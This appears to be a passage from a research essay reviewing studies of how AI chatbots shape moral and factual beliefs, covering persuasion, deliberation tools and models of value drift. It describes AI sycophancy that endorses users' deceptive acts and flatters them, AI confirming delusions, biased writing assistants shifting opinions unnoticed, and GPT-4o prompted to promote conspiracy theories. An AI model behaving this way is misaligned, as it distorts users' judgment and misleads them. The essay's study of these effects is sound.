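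A single conversation is a poor guide to the effect of using a chatbot every day. The effects of most advertisements fade, which is why companies keep paying for them. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the change from a single one or make it larger.

### Advice on moral dilemmas

Some experiments come closer to isolating a moral judgment by fixing the facts in advance. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) used the trolley dilemma, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, a bystander can save them by diverting the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person. In the other, the bystander can save them by pushing a stranger off a bridge into its path. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one life to save five, it sometimes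 argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it.

Each of 767 Americans read one of these answers and then judged one version of the dilemma. Their judgments shifted toward the advice they had read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. About 80 per cent said they would have reached the same judgment without it, so many of them must have underestimated its influence. If the dilemma has a right answer, the chatbot must have moved some people away from it, because it argued for both answers.

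Researchers disagree about whether AI's moral advice influences people more when it comes with reasons. In an experiment reported in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), ChatGPT's moral advice influenced people whether or not it gave a reason. The paper's explanation is that people find hard dilemmas burdensome and will accept almost any advice that relieves them of the burden. But in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), AI recommendations with reasons influenced people about as much as social pressure from other people did, and recommendations without reasons had less influence. In interviews, many participants who had read the AI's reasons called it intellectually superior, saying it had access to humanity's ethical norms and no emotional biases.

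If a verdict without arguments is enough to change people's moral judgments, moral advice differs from the conversations about conspiracy theories, which lost much of their effect when the arguments were removed. This would fit the suspicion that people scrutinise moral claims less than factual ones. A simpler explanation is that the conspiracy believers already had an opinion, while few people have a settled view about trolley problems. A verdict alone might work just as well on a factual question people had never considered, such as how many beetle species live in Peru.

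People do not defer to AI on every moral question. In *A moral Turing test*, participants agreed more with a moral justification when they believed a person had written it, regardless of who actually wrote it. But they often could not tell whether the author was a person or an AI, and in the more complex cases they tended to prefer the AI's judgments without realising they came from an AI. The study measured agreement, so some participants may already have held the opinions they agreed with.

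People also act on an AI's advice about their own lives. In a 2025 British trial, Lennart Luettgau and colleagues had people talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships. Three-quarters later said they had followed its advice, but it brought no lasting improvement in their well-being. People may follow this kind of advice, such as a suggestion to go to bed earlier, without changing any of their values.

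### Writing assistants and flattery

In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had 1,506 people write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that the researchers had set to favour one side when suggesting how to continue a sentence. These people were about twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with the assistant as people who wrote without help. In a survey afterwards, their stated opinions had also moved toward the assistant's side, which suggests they weren't accepting its suggestions only to save effort.

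Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others later ran two larger experiments with more than 2,500 people in total, on subjects including the death penalty. Biased suggestions again shifted people's attitudes, and most participants did not notice the bias. The suggestions influenced people more when they appeared during writing than when people read them as a list. Warning people about the bias before or after they wrote did not remove the effect.

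These experiments are the most relevant so far to the letter refusing a relative a loan. They show that an assistant can influence a writer's opinion on a moral subject while the writer is thinking mainly about wording. But the researchers measured attitudes soon after the writing, so they could not tell whether people still held the new opinion a month later. An opinion about the death penalty can also change because a suggested sentence mentions deterrence or wrongful convictions, which are factual matters.

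AI systems can also strengthen a moral judgment that the user already holds. *Sycophancy* is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. Myra Cheng and colleagues measured its effects on personal conflicts in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). They first found that eleven models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating somebody.

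They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic model or a more even-handed one. Those who talked to the sycophantic model became more convinced that they had been in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more, rated its answers more highly and were more inclined to use it again.

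Cheng and colleagues also found that the sycophantic model was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or address that person's point of view. This may explain part of the effect. People who have hurt a friend usually realize it by thinking about the friend, and a conversation that leaves the friend out gives them no reason to reconsider. However, the researchers measured willingness to make amends, not what people later did, and someone who feels justified on the day of a quarrel may still call the friend a week later.

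### What happens in ordinary conversations

In all these experiments, researchers chose the subject or the AI's behaviour. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and the team analysed about 1.5 million conversations from its chatbot service, Claude.ai, between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, AI models read and classified the conversations, and the team saw only statistics and summaries.

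They looked for conversations that could leave people with less control over their own lives, and distinguished three ways this could happen. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI could distort her beliefs about *reality* by convincing her that the forest is worthless scrub when it contains endangered species. It could distort her *value judgment* by pressuring her into thinking that economic needs outweigh nature when she doesn't really believe this. Or it could distort her *action* by writing her a public comment that doesn't express what she thinks.

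A transcript seldom shows what somebody really values, so the researchers mostly graded each conversation's *potential* for distortion, from none to severe. The potential for reality distortion was severe if the AI confirmed a delusion, for example by agreeing that a user's family was part of an organised plot to stalk them. The potential for value distortion was severe if the user routinely left moral judgments to the AI. The researchers then looked for signs that distortion had actually occurred.

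| What the AI may distort | What counted as a sign that it had happened | Conversations with such a sign |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The user adopts a false belief or becomes surer of one, or acts on it | 0.048% |
| Value judgments | The user adopts a value from the AI and later regrets or disowns it | None detected |
| Actions | The user acts on the AI's guidance and later regrets it or disowns the action | 0.018% |

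Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, severe potential for reality distortion, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service handling 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 of them daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1 per cent of those about software, which made up about 40 per cent of use.

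In conversations where value distortion was possible, users had nearly always asked for a moral verdict, such as whether they had been wrong or whether a partner was treating them badly. The AI often answered confidently, calling people it knew only from the user's account "toxic" or "narcissistic", and users rarely objected. When false beliefs were at stake, the problem usually grew during the conversation because users built on each confirmation. Conversations with potential for value distortion more often stayed at the same level, as users repeatedly asked for reassurance about a single situation.

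In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, about 80 per cent of ratings were positive. The share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential for any kind of distortion, and for those in which users had apparently come to believe something false. It was lower for those with signs that users had taken actions they regretted. If developers train preference models on such ratings, they might teach an AI to take over people's judgments.

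Sharma and colleagues tested whether selecting answers with one of Anthropic's own preference models changes how often those answers are disempowering. For each of 360 invented prompts, they had Claude write up to 32 answers and chose the one that the preference model scored highest. This did not change the rate of disempowering answers much, so this preference model neither strongly favored such answers nor reliably protected users from them.

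The researchers are cautious about the ratings because only some users leave them, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. Worrying conversations became more common in the rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether the models, the users, or only the mix of users leaving ratings had changed. They also warn against treating their rates as precise or applying them to other companies' chatbots. In a check of 50 conversations, the classifier matched a human's grade 74 per cent of the time and was within one grade 96 per cent of the time.

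### Why nobody detected a distorted value

There are two plausible explanations for why no value distortion has been detected. One is that it hardly ever happens. A user who asks whether her partner is abusive probably already believes that abuse is wrong, and wants help deciding whether his behaviour counts as abuse. If the AI wrongly says that it does, she may end a good relationship because of a false belief about her partner, without any change in her values.

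The other explanation is that users' values do change, but the conversation doesn't show it. The researchers counted a value as distorted only if the user later expressed regret about it or disowned it, and also blamed the AI. This test would miss anyone who adopts a new value and is content with it.

The test for false beliefs was easier to meet than the test for values because it did not require users to express regret. A user who thanked the AI for telling him about a plot that did not exist could count, and most users in this group went on believing what the AI had told them. If the researchers had counted only users who expressed regret, the figure of 0.048 per cent would have been much lower. So comparing it with the figure of zero for values does not show that AI changes factual beliefs more often than values.

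The researchers also required regret for actions, and they found some cases that met this requirement. But actions have consequences that the user can see. In a typical case, a user sent a partner or relative a message the AI had written, got a bad reaction and came back to complain. One summary includes the phrase "it wasn't me". A changed opinion about what partners owe each other may not provoke any reaction, so the user has less reason to come back and complain.

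Finding no cases among 1.5 million conversations rules out little. If the classifier missed nothing, the true rate would very probably be below one in 500,000. But if only one in every thousand affected users expressed regret in the same conversation, the true rate could be as high as one in 500, about four times the rate the researchers detected for false beliefs. The study does not report what proportion of affected users express regret in the same conversation.

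To find out whether AI changes what users believe or value, researchers would have to talk to users later or follow them across conversations. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation on its own, and they say that their failure to find distorted values is not evidence that there were none. They also could not properly check whether the classifier detects distorted values, because they found no clear example to test it on. Yet they report that conversations with distorted values received low ratings in a separate sample, which implies that the classifier flagged at least a few there.

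Even a perfect classifier would not have measured the spread of false moral beliefs, because the researchers defined distortion relative to a person's own values. Suppose a mine owner asks a chatbot whether he is right to keep medicine from the miners, and it tells him that he is. His value judgment still matches his values, so it isn't distorted under this definition. If the chatbot instead talked him into sharing the medicine and he later regretted it, the researchers would have to count that as a distortion. Their definition is suitable for studying whether people remain in charge of their own lives, but it can't be used to determine whether AI makes a society's values better or worse.

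### What a fair comparison would need

None of the experiments described here measured changes in factual beliefs and in values under the same conditions. A fairer experiment could recruit people who are unsure whether lobsters feel pain, and others who accept that they do but are unsure whether it is wrong to boil them alive. The same AI would argue with both groups for the same length of time. The two groups would need to be equally confident at the start and care equally about their question, because differences in confidence or concern could affect persuasion more than the difference between facts and values does. The researchers would also have to keep the facts constant for the second group, so that the AI could not persuade them by making new factual claims about lobsters.

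Such an experiment would show which belief was easier to change, but entrenchment concerns how hard a belief is to change back. To measure that, the researchers would need to return some months later and argue the opposite case to both groups. Of the experiments above, only the one in which GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories included anything like this, and a single conversation was enough to undo the false beliefs. For a comparable test of moral beliefs, researchers would need to find people whose values had shifted after talking to an AI, and then see whether a good argument, or a conversation with someone harmed by their new values, could shift them back.

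## Does AI weaken or strengthen the tests of moral beliefs?

Someone who picks up a false moral belief from a chatbot can still lose it if something else challenges it. In the past, people have sometimes given up such beliefs because of evidence against the factual claims behind them, protest by the people the beliefs harmed, experience of how those people lived, or comparison with groups that lived by other norms. AI systems can affect all four. Researchers have measured some of the effects, but several of the most important claims still rest on argument rather than measurement.

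### One assistant, two mistakes

Suppose a country's farmers and officials all consult the same AI assistant. It tells farmers to grow wheat every year instead of alternating it with peas, which restore nitrogen to the soil. It also helps the health ministry write the rules for hospital waiting lists, and it gives half the usual weight to the interests of a minority that makes up a fifth of the population.

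| | Wheat every year | A minority counts for half |
|---|---|---|
| What the mistake causes | The harvest falls by a tenth over several years | Minority patients wait longer, and more of them die |
| Who notices first | Farmers, then grain merchants and people who buy bread | The patients, their families and some nurses |
| What the assistant's summaries could hide | The cause, and for a time the size of the fall | The number of deaths, the complaints, and the existence of the lower weight |
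| What happens whatever the reports say | The country runs short of grain | People die whom equal treatment would have saved |

The assistant could conceal the farming mistake for a while. If it also summarised reports from the districts, it might blame the poor yields on dry weather, and the ministry might accept this for years. But its summaries can't increase the supply of grain. Eventually the country has to import wheat or eat less, and people who buy bread want to know why.

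The deaths are as real as the missing grain, and anyone who visited the cemeteries could count them. But officials who accept that these patients should get less weight have no reason to see the deaths as a failure, because they wrote the rules to put other patients first.

A moral counterpart to the failed crop would have to happen regardless of what was reported, and the officials themselves would have to want to avoid it. Refusal to cooperate comes closest. If nurses from the minority stop coming to work, wards close for everyone, much as sugar production fell in Jamaica when freedpeople left the estates. But nurses from the majority could close the same wards to defend an unfair privilege, so a closure alone doesn't show that the nurses' cause is just.

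A false moral belief can also protect a false factual one by shifting the harm onto people whom nobody consults. When the harvest falls by a tenth, the ministry has to decide who will eat less. If it halves the rations of a fifth of the population, it saves a tenth of the grain, and everyone else eats as before. The people who could change the farming advice then never feel the shortage.

### The facts behind a prejudice

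Many moral beliefs depend on factual claims that an AI can argue against. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues) tested whether arguing against such claims also changes how people feel about the group concerned. The researchers recruited 1,224 Americans who believed at least one antisemitic conspiracy theory, such as that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. Some discussed their belief with a chatbot that argued against their reasons for it. Others chatted about working from home, and a third group only read that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory.

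The debunking conversation reduced belief by 16 per cent compared with the unrelated chat, and worked better than the bare warning. On average, it did not make people more favourable towards Jews. But among the 266 who had rated Jews unfavourably at the start, ratings rose by about 7 points on a 100-point scale. In the main analysis, about half of each change remained after a month. A simpler comparison of the groups at one month still showed an effect on belief, but no clear effect on feelings.

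This is some evidence for Buchanan's view that correcting facts can correct moral attitudes too, but it is limited because a favourability rating is not a belief about what anyone owes to Jews. Sharma and colleagues also treated this kind of change as legitimate. In their study of Claude.ai, they did not count a shift in a user's values as a distortion if it happened because the AI had corrected a factual misunderstanding.

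An AI can also supply false premises, as GPT-4o did when Costello and colleagues told it to promote conspiracy theories. When evidence refutes a premise, an AI can suggest another. The nineteenth-century critics of women's education had to think of their second argument themselves, whereas someone in their position today could get ten new arguments from an AI in a minute.

Correction by AI may also leave people no better at correcting themselves. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that conversations with AI reduced people's belief in false claims but gave them no lasting skill in recognising such claims. If so, people corrected by one assistant will still depend on the accuracy of the next assistant they use.

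### The cost of ignoring protest

In Railton's account, discontent changes a norm by making it harder to maintain, but AI can make it easier again. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined about a decade of data on unrest in China with local governments' purchasing records. They found that unrest in an area led its government to buy more facial-recognition technology, which reduced later unrest. The data cover cameras, not chatbots, and we can't tell from them whether people stopped protesting because they were satisfied or afraid. But governments that bought the technology had fewer protests without having to settle anyone's grievance.

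Language models can do some of the same work. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI sharply reduces the money and labour needed to watch a whole population. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) describes accounts, since banned, whose users had ChatGPT debug a tool for monitoring social media and analyse screenshots of announcements of protests about the rights of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China.

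AI could also weaken protest by replacing workers, although so far this is only an argument. A strike works because the employer needs the workers. If machines could run the mines in the mining society, the owners could ignore a strike that would once have ruined them, and the miners would lose their main means of influence without anyone silencing them.

AI could help protesters too. A miner who cannot write well could use a chatbot to draft a complaint in the language of the courts, and a small group could use one to search thousands of pages of company records for evidence of neglect. But governments and mine owners have the same tools and usually more money to spend on them. And when officials use AI to summarise the letters they receive, it can reduce a thousand separate accounts of neglect to one line about "concerns over waiting times".

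### Meeting people through a machine

If the ruling family in the mining society had bought a machine to look after its child, the child would never have come to care about a nurse from the despised group. AI may reduce such contact by doing work that used to bring people into one another's homes.

But people often avoid such contact, and AI may make it easier to approach. Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, asked American Democrats and Republicans to choose between a three-minute conversation about immigration with someone from the other party and some time thinking about their own death. On average, people found the conversation about as unpleasant as 9.7 minutes of thinking about death. When the partner was a chatbot playing a typical member of the other party, the figure fell to 5.1 minutes.

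Before these conversations, Democrats thought the average Republican opposed environmentally friendly products, though Republicans on average moderately support them. Ten minutes with the chatbot made the Democrats' estimates more accurate. In another of the five studies, 67 per cent of people who had talked to such a chatbot chose a real conversation with an opponent over thinking about death, compared with 61 per cent of those who had chatted about cats and dogs. But most of the extra warmth that people felt towards the other party after talking to such a chatbot disappeared within a week.

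The chatbots were also more extreme than the people they represented. On a five-point scale of environmental concern, real Republicans averaged 3.7 and their chatbot 3.1. The chatbot still improved Democrats' estimates of Republicans' concern, because those estimates had been even further off. In the mining society, a chatbot representing the miners might be no more accurate than the owners' own beliefs. If it had learned about the miners from the owners' letters and newspapers, it would describe contented workers, which is what the owners already believe.

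Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst (2026), in *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?*, had 658 white Americans talk with GPT-4o about Latin American immigrants. Conversations that emphasised an identity both groups share made participants less inclined to see two separate groups. But the researchers warn of a gap between how people classify others and how they behave. Both experiments used AI to produce an account of other people. Using AI to translate or pass on what actual miners had said would be closer to testimony, because the miners could say things the AI's developers did not expect.

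### Comparing ways of life

Konstantinov could measure the effect of vernalization because some fields had been sown without it. If every farm followed the same AI assistant's advice, there would be no untreated fields to compare until somebody planted a trial plot. A moral comparison needs people who live by a different norm, which is much harder to arrange than a trial plot.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) suggests how such groups might lose what distinguishes them. In its simulation, each user has a personal assistant and is also influenced by other people. Some values suit conditions across the whole society, and others suit only the user's own community. In one plotted case, the user kept up with society-wide conditions after a delay but drifted away from what suited the community, and the assistant then kept the user there. This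 happened partly because the researchers gave the society-wide values twice as many dimensions as the community values. Nobody has yet shown that AI is doing this to real communities.

Each religious or political group might instead adopt an assistant that shares its outlook, which would preserve the differences between groups. But members would then learn about other groups mainly from an assistant that agreed with their own, so few people would learn from those differences.

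AI could make it much easier for people to compare their own society's moral practices with another's, if they want to. A parent who believes that children need to be hit could ask what happened in Sweden, which banned hitting children in 1979, and get a summary of Swedish-language research that she couldn't read herself. She might find that Swedish children did not become unmanageable. If she thinks that parents have a duty to punish whatever the results, she will need an argument that doesn't depend on results.

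### When restraint does not pay

Comparing groups is useful only if people copy what is better, but they may copy what is more profitable instead. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) describes a case in which good behaviour becomes less common for this reason.

Two people who do not know each other's character can each cooperate or defect. In Ao and Wu's example, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. *Selfish* people care only about points. *Conditional cooperators* also get satisfaction worth another 3 points when both cooperate, so they will cooperate if they think the other person is at least 50 per cent likely to do so.

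Suppose that 40 per cent of people are conditional cooperators. That is too few for them to take the risk, so everyone defects and gets 1 point. Now let people act through one of two AI systems, and let each person see which one the other has chosen. A "moral AI" can only cooperate. The other kind leaves its user free to do either. The following then happens:

1. Some conditional cooperators choose the moral AI, because it proves that they will cooperate. Other conditional cooperators who meet them can then safely cooperate too. In equilibrium, 70 per cent of conditional cooperators choose it.
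2. Selfish people keep the unrestricted AI and defect against everyone, including those who can no longer defend themselves.
3. Selfish people now average about 2.1 points and conditional cooperators about 1.3. Both do better than before, but the selfish gain more.
4. Ao and Wu assume that whichever type earns more becomes more common. The share of conditional cooperators falls until it reaches one in six, where nobody wants the moral AI any longer.

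Everyone then defects and gets 1 point, as at the beginning. But without the moral AI, the share of conditional cooperators would have stayed at 40 per cent.

Less transparency limits the damage. If people can see the other person's AI only half the time, commitment is less useful, and the share of conditional cooperators stops falling at one in three. A moral AI whose restrictions occasionally fail has the opposite effect. Because it is slightly more attractive to users, they adopt it for longer, and the share falls a little further.

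Ao and Wu also let people refuse to deal with someone after seeing that person's AI, which makes a much better outcome possible. If everyone refuses to deal with users of the unrestricted AI, even selfish people adopt the moral one, everybody gets 3 points, and conditional cooperators stop losing ground. But there are other possible equilibria in which selfish people still do better, and conditional cooperators never earn more than selfish people. If refusing yields half a point, conditional cooperators can lose ground even when they are only a tenth of the population. In the basic version, that is too few for anyone to adopt the moral AI.

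The model leaves out most of what affects people's characters, including upbringing, reputation and punishment. People in this society have found only that restraint earns less when others can exploit it, which is no evidence that exploiting people is right. But an observer might conclude that they had tried cooperation and found good reason to reject it. As in Hanson's competition among cultures, selection favors behavior that succeeds, whether or not it is right.

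### Minds built to be content

Animals cannot argue or organise against their treatment, as oppressed people have done, but AI may help people recognise their distress. In 2022 Elodie Briefer and colleagues trained a neural network on more than 7,000 recorded pig calls. It correctly classified calls as coming from good or bad situations about 92 per cent of the time. A similar system could alert a farmer when pigs are distressed, but it could not settle how much their distress should count.

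AI might also create new beings in this position. Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether a computer system could have feelings. At first sight, digital minds seem much better placed than pigs, because they could speak for themselves in any language.

Someone would have designed what digital workers say. An owner who wanted cheap labor would have a strong incentive to make them approve of their work, even if it made them miserable. They might sincerely campaign against their own liberation. People who learn from childhood to expect little usually still feel some discontent, but a developer could train a system until it never complained, and its silence would then be no evidence of whether it suffered.

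An AI's complaints would not be reliable evidence of suffering either, since a language model learns to write about suffering from people who have suffered. A society that took every complaint at face value could make a serious mistake in the other direction, for example by giving votes to systems that feel nothing. Whoever could afford the most copies might then win every election.

To find out whether such a system suffers, researchers would need evidence that the developer had not shaped. They might examine the system's internal processes as well as its statements, or compare its reports with those of a version not trained to be content. It is uncertain whether either method would work. Both also depend on someone wanting to know the answer, and the owner of the digital workers would have good reason to avoid finding out.

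### Tools for moral argument

Several research groups are trying to build AI that improves moral and political discussion. The best-known early example is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2024 and named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain how it works:

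1. Members of a small group each write down their opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age.
2. One language model drafts many statements that the group might accept.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system holds a simulated election among them.
4. Members criticise the winning statement, and the system repeats the process to produce a revised version.

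In experiments with British participants, people preferred the AI mediator's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The AI's first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to the number of people who held them. After group members criticised these statements, the revised versions gave minority opinions somewhat more than their proportional weight.

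This could help a minority that takes part. But the system searches for a statement the group will endorse, so a group of mine owners would get a well-written version of the belief that needs testing. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a related objection, that aiming at consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the system did not assess whether participants' claims were true, and that participants never talked directly with each other. They also warn that its predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English. In a mixed group, its predictions might therefore be least accurate for the miners.

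An earlier version could choose the statement that best satisfied the group's least satisfied member. If the group included miners, this rule would make their suffering hard to ignore, but it would give the same weight to a single owner's objection to sharing the medicine.

In a second project from 2024, ProgressGym, Tianyi Qiu and colleagues trained language models on texts from nine centuries. Researchers can use these models to test whether a method for teaching values to AI keeps up with moral change, predicts it, or allows for the AI's own influence on it. A method that kept sixteenth-century values would do badly. But a method could do well just by following opinion, because the texts record how values changed, and people still have to decide which changes were improvements.

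More recent work has tried to prepare people for discussion instead of drafting their conclusions. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, assigned 1,173 Americans to groups of three to discuss a disputed policy, such as work requirements for public health insurance. Beforehand, some talked for seven minutes with an AI that gave no opinions but asked what they knew, what they were assuming, and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing, and still others watched an unrelated video.

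The groups that had talked to the AI had better discussions than either of the others, by around 0.3 of the typical spread in scores. They gave better reasons and treated counterarguments with more respect, and nearly all the improvement came from groups whose members disagreed. The language model that had asked the questions also scored the discussions, though a second model and a small human check supported its scores. Participants who used the AI tended to change their opinions before the discussion, while the others changed theirs after it. If people regularly used AI this way, they might settle their views before hearing from anyone the policy would affect.

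An assistant could also expose inconsistencies by asking what someone is assuming. It might have pointed out to Richard Furman that his reading of the Golden Rule took the justice of slavery for granted. People do respond to such challenges. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), about a third of participants reversed their judgment of a trolley dilemma after reading an AI's counterargument. But a counterargument opposes a person's view whether or not that view is right, so it can also move people away from the right answer.

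*Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, because people have little time for discussion. This would let far more people's opinions count, but the person whose mind most needs changing would not take part in the discussion. A mine owner's representative could receive a miner's evidence and even change its position in response, and the owner might never learn what the miner had said.

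### Assistants that serve present values

Most assistants exist to help users get what they want, so they may also protect those wants from examination. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero built their model to study this worry. In it, conditions change at a steady rate, and the values that suit them change too. Feedback from experience pulls a user's values toward the ones that fit now. The assistant learns the user's values from past behaviour, so it always lags behind the user, and it pulls the user back toward what it has learned. In the long run, the user trails current conditions by:

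1/f + p/(u × f) steps

Here *f* is the strength of feedback, *p* is the strength of the assistant's pull, and *u* is how quickly it updates its picture of the user. With the default values in Tomašev and colleagues' simulations (*f* = 0.05, *p* = 0.1, *u* = 0.1), the user is 20 steps behind without an assistant and 40 steps behind with one.

The same assistant might delay correction more for beliefs that get less feedback. Suppose feedback on some moral value is only a fifth as strong (*f* = 0.01). The formula then gives a lag of 100 steps without the assistant and 200 with it. The assistant doubles the lag in both cases, but this adds 100 steps here and only 20 when feedback is stronger. So the assistant could widen an existing gap between values and facts even if it treats them the same way.

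Users in the model keep relying on an assistant as long as it seems to agree with them, which can produce what Tomašev and colleagues call a "trust trap". With the default values, a user who is 40 steps out of date has an assistant that is 50 steps out of date. The user sees only the 10-step difference and trusts the assistant. Sycophancy makes the trap harder to escape by hiding even that difference.

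Faster updating helps, since the assistant adds 4 steps instead of 20 if *u* rises to 0.5. But the model assumes the right target is whatever fits current conditions, and Tomašev and colleagues say they make no ethical claims. In the mining society, current conditions reward indifference to the miners, so a user who adapted quickly would only become indifferent sooner. The assistant in the model also cannot move ahead of its user, for instance by asking a question the user had not considered, as the AI did in the experiment by Li and colleagues.

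*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes assistants that distinguish a person's passing impulses from the values they would endorse on reflection. That would help someone who flatters a colleague and later regrets it, but it would do less for a mine owner who, after years of calm reflection, still thinks the miners matter less.

Some people will want to shield their values from criticism. Religious and political communities have long kept their members away from critics, and members have often shown their loyalty by staying away. Members could now ask for an assistant that answers every doubt in the community's favour. Developers could instead offer one that questions its users, but people in the experiments on flattery preferred the model that agreed with them. If users choose freely, those most certain of a false moral belief will probably be the least likely to choose an assistant that might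 make them doubt it.
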